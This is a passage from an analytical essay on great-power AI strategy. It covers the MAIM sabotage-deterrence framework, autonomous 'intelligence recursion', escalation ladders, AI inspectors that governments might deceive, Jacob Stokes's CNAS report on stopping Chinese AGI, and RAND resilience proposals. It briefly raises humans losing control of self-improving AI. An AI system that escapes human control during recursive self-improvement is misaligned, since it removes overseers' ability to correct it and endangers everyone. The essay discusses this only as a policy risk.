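The last option is a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else and use it to gain a monopoly on power. A congressional commission proposed such a project in November 2024, modeled on the Manhattan Project, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* (2025). In March 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project."

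Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to attack such a project before it could succeed, and Hendrycks doubts that anyone could hide it. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), an interview with the legal publication Lawfare, he says that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. Staffing the project would also be difficult, he argues in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post introducing the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, because many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries and many others would fail to get a security clearance.

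### Why a rival would interfere

The Center for AI Safety argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system and dominates them or loses control of it. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project without deciding which outcome is more likely.

This makes the argument easier to accept than Yudkowsky's. One reader of the LessWrong post liked that it would persuade governments that believe superintelligence is possible but don't believe anyone would lose control of it. But those governments would also have to believe that a controlled superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts.

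Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an AI might help locate nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or design an effective defense against ballistic missiles. Any of these would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He thinks an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be less likely to provoke sabotage between superpowers, because it would mostly help weaker groups that lack nuclear weapons. Superpowers would share an interest in keeping such an AI from spreading.

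### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such an advantage is AI research itself. Engineers already use AI to help build better AI, but the authors reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous research, in which each generation of AIs designs the next without human involvement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its owner could run 10,000 copies in parallel, day and night, and together they would do as much work as a million human researchers. By comparison, Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200 in the Lawfare interview.

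Progress would speed up by much less than the increase in labor, because the copies would have to share a limited number of chips to test their ideas, and some experiments take weeks no matter who designs them. But *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that even if recursion made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into one year.

A small lead could then grow into a large one. Suppose one country starts a recursion at ten times the ordinary pace while its rival is six months behind. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress. If the rival then starts its own recursion at the same speed, it will remain five years' worth of progress behind. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, use similar reasoning in their 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.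 They direct it at those who doubt that either superpower could pull decisively ahead when the American and Chinese projects are probably only months apart.

If the improvements came fast enough and did not soon level off, they could lead to what researchers since the 1960s have called an intelligence explosion. People would have little time to examine each generation of AI before it built the next. Hendrycks told Lawfare that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think humans might lose control of the process.

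Hendrycks and colleagues think officials afraid of falling behind could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, much as some Americans said during the Cold War that they would be "better dead than Red." The total risk would grow if several powers took the same gamble. Five independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, would together carry about a 41 percent chance of at least one.

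The framework's main red line is recursion rather than AGI because, as Hendrycks and Khoja concede, a rival would not know what to avoid if the threat were tied to a threshold as vague as "AGI". Recursion, meaning a huge fleet of AIs engineering its own successors, is more definite, although critics question whether outsiders would recognize it in time.

### An exposed project and a ladder of responses

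Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are able to disrupt each other's frontier AI projects, because protecting such a project is much harder than disrupting it. They estimate that burying a data center, for instance, would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The chips would also be harder to cool and replace. Rivals would have several extra years to interfere, and thick concrete would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and Khoja add that fortifying a project would take effort away from research, so a country that did it might fall behind in the race.

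The paper lists the possible responses from mildest to most severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which quietly degrades the project. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in a way that the rival will notice.
4. Kinetic strikes on data centers.
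5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The second, third and fourth steps are forms of deterrence by denial. The fifth adds punishment and introduces the risks of any other conflict between great powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the Lawfare interview. He wants states to develop better cyberattacks, partly so that leaders have an option to use before missiles. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, that the United States should develop its ability to launch cyberattacks on data centers as a deterrent. In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They want the threat to make attacks rare, but that works only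 if governments are willing to carry it out.

The threat of sabotage might deter a government by making a bid for superintelligence a bad investment. Suppose the bid costs $500 billion and the government values success at $5 trillion. With an even chance of success, the expected gain is $2.5 trillion, so the bid looks worthwhile. If likely sabotage lowers the chance to 2 percent, the expected gain falls to $100 billion, which is less than the bid costs. The government breaks even at 10 percent. But if it values success at $50 trillion, it breaks even at 1 percent, so a rival would need to make sabotage much more certain to deter it.

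According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this kind of restraint doesn't require a treaty, only that governments recognize the situation they are in. The resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence and leave governments free to compete in other areas. Hendrycks told Lawfare that these could include robotics, chips and drones.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stalemate to hold without deliberate effort. The United States and the Soviet Union came to depend on nuclear deterrence as a by-product of building large arsenals, but the two countries had to work to keep it from breaking down. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measures for AI that draw on that experience.

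*Superintelligence Strategy* first recommends that each side explain the escalation ladder to the other in advance. In 1965 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published a similar ladder, with 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Suppose an American cyberattack shuts down a Chinese data center. If Beijing knows that this is Washington's usual warning about an AI project, it can respond to the warning. Otherwise, it may think the attack is the start of a war.

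*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for large data centers to be built far from cities, so that fewer people would be in the way of a strike. The superpowers similarly put many of their nuclear missiles in remote areas, and American strategists at times favored aiming at military bases instead of cities, a policy known as city avoidance. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that disabling a data center's power plant would cause much more trouble if the plant also served a city.

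*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree not to harden their data centers. The idea comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defenses against each other's missiles. A country with a good missile shield might think it could attack first and survive the response. Its rival, fearing this, might attack before the shield was ready. A fortified data center could create the same fear, because its owner could pursue superintelligence without worrying about sabotage. The paper argues that even a rumor of such a data center could be dangerous.

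Hendrycks extends this reasoning to computer security. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* he recommends that companies defend their models against terrorists and disloyal employees, but puts much less weight on keeping out a superpower's intelligence service. He told Lawfare that security this strong would take years, hurt American competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. One LessWrong commenter doubted that security could stay at this middle level. The same improvements that keep terrorists out also make it harder for foreign governments to break in, and AI systems that write and check secure software will make further improvements cheaper. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because companies have good commercial reasons to protect their models and would have to deliberately leave them less secure than they could.

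Inspections would help governments tell a destabilizing project from ordinary AI services. Both can run on the same chips, so a government relying only on spies might attack the wrong data center. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden military preparations. President Eisenhower proposed the idea to the Soviet Union in 1955, but the treaty was not signed until 1992. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to let inspectors in, since showing that a data center was harmless would make an attack on it less likely.

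Human inspectors might leak trade secrets or military information, so *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AIs could eventually do some of the inspecting, an idea it calls speculative. An AI on the site would examine the code and report only whether the project was following the rules. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the government under inspection would know how the AI inspector worked and control everything it saw, and could therefore practice deceiving the inspector in private. Another noted that a country can more easily show that a nuclear reactor is for civilian use than that an AI is.

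Joint off-switches would extend mutual vulnerability by giving rival states a shared way to shut down a project without attacking it. The closest Cold War equivalent may be the dual-key system for the American Thor missiles based in Britain from 1959 to 1963. Launching a missile required both a British and an American officer, so either government could prevent a launch. A similar switch for AI would be less destructive than a cyberattack, but countries would have to trust that it worked and that rivals would not use it to disrupt harmless services.

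The Cold War record offers mixed support for this approach. It shows that bitter rivals can agree to remain vulnerable to attack and to let each other observe their military activities. But the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, so governments that accept such limits may later decide they are better off without them.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to prevent superintelligence forever. In their conclusion, they imagine countries growing much richer as ordinary AI spreads through their economies. With more to gain from trade and more to lose from conflict, the great powers might become friendlier. They could then begin a slow intelligence recursion together, under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

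One LessWrong commenter interpreted the proposal to mean that, because of the threat of sabotage, neither the United States nor China could build superintelligence without at least the other's implicit consent. Each country would therefore have a veto, which it could use to demand safety precautions or a larger share of the benefits.

The paper is less clear about how the powers would get from the standoff to this joint project. Wealth from AI might make them friendlier, but it could also pay for better weapons and hidden data centers. They would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and a country that was falling behind might accept more risk than a country that felt secure. Hendrycks and Khoja later described a more modest intermediate goal. They want deterrence to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system with reliable verification.

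### A forecast and a recommendation

The framework predicts that a great power will sabotage a rival that gets close to superintelligence, and that the rival, expecting this, will hold back. Under the framework, states should also prepare to carry out sabotage, announce when they would resort to it, and keep their own projects vulnerable to it.

Within a few weeks in early 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors made inconsistent statements about whether MAIM already exists. They wrote that it already describes the strategic position of the AI superpowers, while Hendrycks wrote on LessWrong that states were "already approaching" such a dynamic. In a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he and Schmidt predicted that it "will become the default regime." Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing "where the world might be at later," and did not claim that China was thinking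 this way yet.

The statements differ partly because they describe different things. In 2025 the great powers already spied on each other and could damage each other's data centers. Whether they would regard a rival's AI project as a threat to their survival depended on how seriously their leaders took superintelligence, which Hendrycks expected to change as AI improved. They had the ability to attack before they had the motive, but deterrence requires both, and the rival must know about them.

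Delaney treats the framework as a forecast of how great powers will behave, while AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* presents it as a proposal to fill a "dangerous strategic vacuum," which would mean that no such deterrent exists yet. AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor in chief, has published both criticism of his framework and his defense of it.

The forecast is supported mostly by an argument about states' interests. States have sabotaged nuclear programs that frightened them, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement, because their job is to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. But a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, crediting the journalist Robert Wright, asked why nobody had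 visibly sabotaged American AI projects if a rational adversary should already be doing so. The reader wondered whether rivals were counting on stealing the technology instead. Rivals might also be sabotaging projects in secret, or might not have believed that superintelligence was near. The absence of visible sabotage doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes it harder to support the claim that MAIM already restrains anyone.

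A reader could accept the forecast in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states will sabotage rival AI projects, yet reject its advice to leave data centers vulnerable. A government that expects sabotage has an obvious reason to fortify its data centers, and staying vulnerable makes sense only if its rival does too and each can check on the other. The paper's advice could also appeal to someone who doubts the forecast, because announcing a threat of sabotage could create deterrence between states that would not otherwise have considered it.

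Hendrycks and Schmidt gave their advice most directly in the TIME essay, writing that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation." A LessWrong moderator who otherwise praised the paper complained that it kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable, seemingly to help make them come true. That criticism seems right, though there is some reason to write this way, since deterrence depends on what governments believe, and persuading them that it already exists may help create it. Writing this way also makes it harder for readers to separate the paper's predictions from its attempts to persuade.

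### Compared with the 2023 call

Hendrycks and colleagues place their strategy between accelerating AI development and pausing it. Both their framework and Yudkowsky's call would have states disable a data center if necessary. Yudkowsky wants the threat to enforce a worldwide ban, whereas in the 2025 framework each power threatens its rivals to protect itself, and a government may develop AI freely as long as it does not seek dominance.

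The 2025 framework therefore requires less agreement at the beginning, since it could start with two governments making separate threats and signing nothing. But it also offers less protection from loss of control, because the powers could keep improving their systems until a recursion starts. Anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that ordinary development could produce a lethal system would consider that much too late to intervene.

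The two approaches have since moved closer together. Hendrycks and Khoja describe escalation ladders, transparency and verification as the foundation for agreements that states could enforce. They think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. MIRI's drafters have tried to write rules for such a system. The remaining disagreement is largely about order. MIRI wants governments to agree before they rely on the threat, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push governments into agreeing.

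### Who welcomed it

Much of the initial press coverage focused on what the paper opposed. Semafor presented it as a warning against a crash program for superintelligence, as did Fortune in Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (2025).

The most enthusiastic endorsement came from Varun Krovi, who ran the Center for AI Safety's own advocacy arm. He thought no earlier plan for dealing with AI as a security problem had been as bold, smart or practical, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that people in national security had been receptive to the general idea that AI can be both useful and dangerous, which falls short of support for MAIM.

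On LessWrong, the moderator who objected to the talk of inevitability still chose the post for wider attention. The moderator thought it did a great job of explaining AI risk to the US national security establishment, and appreciated that it openly listed conventional strikes as an option. A commenter who worked in Washington policy circles was puzzled that people who worry about AI avoided the subject. The commenter wrote that in Washington it would be a gaffe to call something a major national security threat and then rule out ever using military force against it. Others replied that the ridicule of Yudkowsky in 2023 had made people cautious. One reader thought national security officials might have taken his essay more seriously if he had included an escalation ladder and explained how countries would reach an agreement and track the chips.

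In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja published a reply to the accumulated criticism. Khoja thought it perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original paper. They dropped the emphasis on resemblance to nuclear deterrence, saying that MAIM relies on preempting a project, not on retaliating for an attack. They argued that a saboteur doesn't have to reveal itself, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start. They also argued that the framework would be worth having even if a rival pressed on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose safer research methods, and would reveal its aims to everyone else by refusing to negotiate.

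## Planning for the United States to stop China, and what governments have said

Under MAIM, each power threatens sabotage and faces the same threat. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, is written only for the United States. It advises Washington to prepare for the possibility of stopping China from developing AGI, and none of its nine recommendations is for the United States to halt or cap its own AI development.

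### What Stokes assumes

According to CNAS, Stokes stipulates a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, then uses "informed speculation" to work out how the United States and China might behave in it. He doesn't predict that AGI will arrive. Military planners similarly ask what would happen if an enemy invaded, which can be useful even if an invasion is unlikely.

He is also cautious about what China wants. He looks at Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but Chinese developers don't treat it as their guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does, and may never.

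Other specialists are less equivocal. Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a practical tool. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, citing official plans from 2025 that tie frontier models to industrial modernization, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Both could be partly right, since a country that wants better AI in its factories will buy many of the same chips and train many of the same models as a country that wants AGI. This is a serious difficulty for American planners, who would be preparing to stop a project that China may not have and could mistake ordinary industrial policy for it.

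### Four phases and the laggard's options

Stokes divides the emergence of AGI into four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing it. Most of his recommendations suit this phase. They include keeping American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, tracking how close leading systems are to AGI, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China.

In the second phase, one state is about to reach AGI, and the other has a last chance to prevent it. American models are currently several months ahead, but Stokes thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China in front, perhaps because of its strength in robotics. In that case, he thinks Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centers where China was training the system.

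In the third phase, one state has AGI and the other does not. The lagging state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" (quoted in Wilkins) by infiltrating the facilities or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The lagging state could also bomb the data centers that run the system, or try to acquire the technology. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI. He argues that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify this, but notes that for decades US intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets.

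Some of these options conflict. A spy who wants to copy a system needs it to keep running and its owner to suspect nothing, but sabotage would break the system and probably alert the owner to the intrusion. If an American agency had only one secret way into a Chinese laboratory, it might have to choose between copying the system and sabotaging it.

In the fourth phase, both states have AGI, so neither can stop the other from getting it. The important questions are then how each uses it and whether each can control it.

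Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. If a Chinese model matched people at programming and accounting but could not plan a laboratory experiment, one American official might say that China had AGI, another that it was close, and a third that it was years away. They would disagree about whether to steal the system, bomb it or leave it alone, even if they had all seen the same intelligence reports.

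### An exercise to test intervention

Stokes recommends a scenario exercise in which officials or their stand-ins would work through an invented crisis and have to make decisions with incomplete information.

American research organizations already run similar exercises. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran an exercise on cyberattacks with members of two House committees in July. A bipartisan group played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

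An exercise on stopping AGI would have less experience to draw on than one on cyberattacks. Designers can study how China has conducted cyberattacks, but they have no record of how it responds when another country bombs its data centers. Whoever plays Beijing would have to guess, and that guess would heavily influence the participants' conclusions about escalation.

At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to the way an earlier generation of policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and based policy on the science.

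Even a fairly reliable warning sign can leave analysts unsure whether a rival project is close to AGI. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a Chinese project is within months of it. Their warning sign appears in 80 percent of projects that are that close, but also in 20 percent of projects that are not. In 100 such cases, they would expect 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so seeing the sign would raise the probability to only about 31 percent. If they could reduce the false alarm rate to 2 percent, it would rise to about 82 percent. An exercise could force officials to say in advance what probability, if any, would be high enough for a cyberattack, and what probability would be high enough for a missile strike.

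Planners would also have to choose the facilities and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Planners could therefore become more opposed to a strike as they work through the exercise. The Johnson administration studied China's nuclear sites but did not attack them. But planning can also make a strike easier to order, because it produces a list of targets and gets officials used to the idea.

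### From the report to the headlines

CNAS's executive summary lists the exercise fifth among its nine recommendations and does not mention strikes. Press accounts of the full report are more specific about the options, saying that Stokes asks the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures are feasible. He added the point about intelligence in his remarks on September 3.

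The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, combined the report and the remarks in a story published on September 4. The headline reported that the United States had been urged to consider military strikes to stop China from achieving AGI first. This was accurate but mentioned only the most extreme of several options. The story included the others and Stokes's concern about a general war.

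Much of the later coverage relied on this story, and some of it was less careful. Wilkins, writing in Futurism the same day, kept "consider" in the headline but said the report assumes AGI is inevitable, when Stokes had only stipulated this for the sake of argument. The article also mixed the spoken comparison with nuclear weapons with quotations from the report, as if Stokes had written all of it.

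By September 11, some headlines had dropped the qualification. TechRadar's headline was *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, followed by "says Former Obama Admin Official" (Collins, 2026). In Germany, the full headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a crazy proposal that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. WinFuture also said the aim was to prevent a Chinese breakthrough in superintelligent AI, a much higher threshold than the human-level AGI that Stokes was discussing.

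Another common error was to attribute the idea to the think tank, CNAS. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents and hazards. An AI-generated entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented the strikes as a CNAS proposal. In another report, CNAS states that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views.

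A few outlets were more restrained. The Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times (台灣大紀元), which is fiercely critical of Beijing, reported in *通用AI或很快出現 智庫籲美評估應對手段* (2026) that a think tank was urging Washington to assess how it could respond. The French article gave Stokes's warning about war in its opening lines.

Stokes recommended that the government study the option of bombing, so the headlines that he had called for bombing were wrong. In most circumstances he would presumably not want anyone to use that option. But a government that works out what evidence would justify a strike, and which buildings it would hit, is treating the strike as something it might do.

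### How commentators reacted

The most substantial American criticism came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog in Washington. In the South China Morning Post's story, he warned that striking Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack them because of how China might later use them.

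Hartung's objection is strong against a preventive strike, which would have to rest on a prediction. It is weaker against the exercise, where officials could test that prediction without killing anyone. A critic who also objects to the exercise would have to argue that studying the option is itself harmful.

Two Chinese-language articles objected that Stokes had turned a technology that does not yet exist into a reason to attack China's civilian infrastructure. They were *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the mainland news site Guancha (观察者网), and *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada. Both headlines included the phrase "reckless in the extreme", echoing Hartung. The 华侨网 article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argued that openly discussing such strikes would still damage relations. It also repeated Stokes's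 admission that American intelligence is badly organized for stealing technology.

看看新闻, a television news outlet in Shanghai, was harsher. Its *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) featured Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacking Chinese data centers to American desperation. The outlet told viewers that the think tank had proposed carrying out strikes, omitting the word "consider."

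The argument about poisoned relations has some merit, because China cannot easily tell whether a former official's report is one person's opinion or a hint of what current officials think, and a cautious Chinese planner would prepare for the second. But keeping the subject private would not solve this problem. A leaked secret plan would probably alarm Beijing more than a signed public report, and secrecy would prevent Americans from debating whether the plan was a good idea.

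### What would count as a declaration

A report by a former official is not government policy. A government would have declared a rival's AI project intolerable if someone with authority to speak for it had said publicly what the rival must not build, and that the government would disable the project if the rival built it anyway. Governments already do several things that resemble this in some respects.

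| | Public? | Aimed at a rival's AI progress? | Threatens to disable a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared doctrine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rival crosses a stated line |
| Export controls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Espionage | No | Yes, to watch it or copy it | No |
| Contingency planning | Usually not | Yes | Not unless someone announces the plan |
| Iran's 2026 threats | Yes | No | Yes, as part of a war |

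Export controls are the clearest case of a government openly trying to hold back a rival's AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the thinking behind US policy to officials who came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT, that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that it might give the first country to build it lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from building it first.

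In practice this mostly meant withholding chips. The Biden administration spent two years restricting China's access to advanced processors and the means of making them, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed that decision a few months later.

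These controls have much the same goal as the intervention Stokes wants to plan for, but a country that refuses to sell its own products does not need to attack anyone. The controls also apply whatever China does, whereas a deterrent threat has to be conditional. A Chinese company cannot regain access to the chips by promising to stop short of AGI, so the controls give it no reason to stop there.

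In their main strategy documents, too, neither government declares that it would stop the other from winning the AI race. The White House's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, presents AI as a race that the United States must win. It calls for faster construction of data centers, stricter enforcement of chip controls and closer study of Chinese models, but does not threaten to disable Chinese projects. The same week, China published its own plan for global AI governance, which emphasizes international cooperation and shared safety standards. CSIS interprets a later speech by Xi Jinping as declaring that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. Even on that reading, Xi did not announce that China would prevent the United States from winning.

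### Wartime threats and talk in private

Iran's threats during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel resembled these proposals more closely in form. On March 31, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech. Over the next two days, an Iranian drone reportedly hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

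Iran publicly threatened companies that build AI or supply the chips for it, and then apparently acted on the threat. But as with the earlier strikes on Amazon's data centers, Iran was at war, and the companies could not have prevented the attacks by giving up AI research.

The same is true of attacks in the other direction. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. Georgia Tech describes a missile strike on March 11, apparently also American or Israeli, on a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. So the United States may already have bombed data centers, but a bank's computers are a very different target from a rival's AGI project.

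There is also some evidence of private interest in the idea. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall said he heard "whispers in war colleges and military journals" about solving the AGI problem with kinetic strikes. He called this rhetoric irresponsible and said it was taking hold in capitals around the world, though he did not name them. Officials often discuss options that their governments never adopt, but his account is a reason not to assume that Stokes was the first person in Washington to consider the idea.

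In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes the AI race between the superpowers as "barely controlled," with only financial and physical constraints on it. If he is right, no threat from either government, declared or undeclared, was holding the other back at that point.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

While Stokes was finishing his report, the two governments were also starting to talk. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Trump said afterward that they had discussed guardrails. But the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* complained that AI received little attention next to trade, Taiwan and Iran.

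The meeting had a modest precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment restricts one military use of AI but does not limit how capable an AI either country may build.

Some Chinese scholars want the talks to go further. A text published by CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University, argues that neither country can manage the most serious risks of advanced AI alone, and that AI safety should be on the agenda whenever senior Chinese and American officials meet. This concern is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than to the fear of domination, and it gives both governments a reason to care about safety in each other's laboratories without treating them as targets.

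Stokes wants both the talks and the planning, and thinks Washington will have to accept the tension between them. A channel could help even if the two sides agreed on very little. China could use it to explain a project that looked alarming from outside, and the United States could say which projects would alarm it most. Either government could also use it to make privately the kind of threat that neither has put in its published plans. In September, before another round of talks planned for Washington, Stokes said the best he could hope for was that both sides would find them constructive.

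## What critics propose instead: resilience, restraint or retaliation

A government that gives up threats of sabotage still has to decide what to do if a rival gets close to AGI. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND would have the United States prepare to absorb the shock. Their colleague Michael Mazarr would add a promise not to attack China's AI projects, in return for the same promise from China. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, describe but do not endorse a more aggressive option, in which the United States would fortify its projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who interfered.

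### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Nuclear strategists say that a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to hit back. In the early 1950s, American bombers probably could not have done so. They sat in the open on a limited number of bases, and RAND analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter warned that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy most of them on the ground. That gave both governments a reason to strike first in a crisis. Over the next decade, the Air Force put missiles in concrete silos and, starting in 1960, the Navy sent others to sea in submarines. A president who received a warning of attack could then wait to find out whether it was real without losing the ability to retaliate.

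Frelinger and Mueller model their "AGI Rideout" strategy for AI on developments like these. They propose making the American AI industry harder to knock out and quickly developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review on a blog, lists hardened infrastructure, dispersed sites, spare capacity and protection for key people among the measures for making the industry more resilient. A company with a second site and spare transformers, for example, might lose weeks of work in an attack that would otherwise have stopped it for a year.

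For the second part, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. If the center learned, for example, that China was using AI to direct huge swarms of drones against ships, the agency would try to field a defense before China could exploit its advantage.

These preparations would make a preventive attack less attractive. Suppose a government puts the harm of domination by a rival at 100 and the expected harm of a war at 20. It sees a 60 percent chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, and a 50 percent chance that bombing the project would prevent this. Bombing then averts an expected harm of 30, so it looks worthwhile. If better defenses cut the chance of domination to 20 percent, bombing averts only 10, and the government is better off waiting. Hardening the target has a similar effect because it makes the bombing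 less likely to work.

RAND has some evidence that beliefs about a rival's lead affect decisions in this way. In some of its Day After AGI exercises, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

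But American defenses would mainly give the United States less reason to attack China. China would still have to decide whether it could survive an American breakthrough. Hardening American data centers would make an attack on them less likely to succeed, but *Analytical Evaluation Report* points out that Beijing might take it as a sign that the United States was preparing to pull ahead and dominate China.

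Frelinger and Mueller do not base their strategy on winning the race, because that would require too many things to go right. The United States would have to get to AGI first, gain a large advantage from it quickly and keep that advantage for a long time. Its rivals would have to refrain from attacking in the meantime, and American society would have to cope with the disruption. If each of these five things independently had an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five would be only about 33 percent.

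They do not try to slow AI down either, because they do not want to disrupt American technological progress. The United States could start on their measures without China's agreement, and most would be useful whichever country reached AGI first.

The strategy works best if a lead in AGI is small or short-lived. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller think AGI's benefits may spread gradually, because organizations take time to adopt new technology and a fast follower may catch up. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would also give a country some protection while it was behind. Nikita Lalwani calls this ability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

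A missile defense good enough to change this would be enormous. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably shoot down a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile during its initial climb, since the interceptors would have to cover every possible launch site. Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that nuclear states would also adapt. If Washington feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, it would have good reason to change the rule that only the president can order a launch.

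AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring. It argues that a large lead in AI might help an attacker destroy missile silos before they fire, as well as find the submarines and mobile launchers that Hendrycks worries about. Even *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would protect a country without a comparable AI industry only temporarily.

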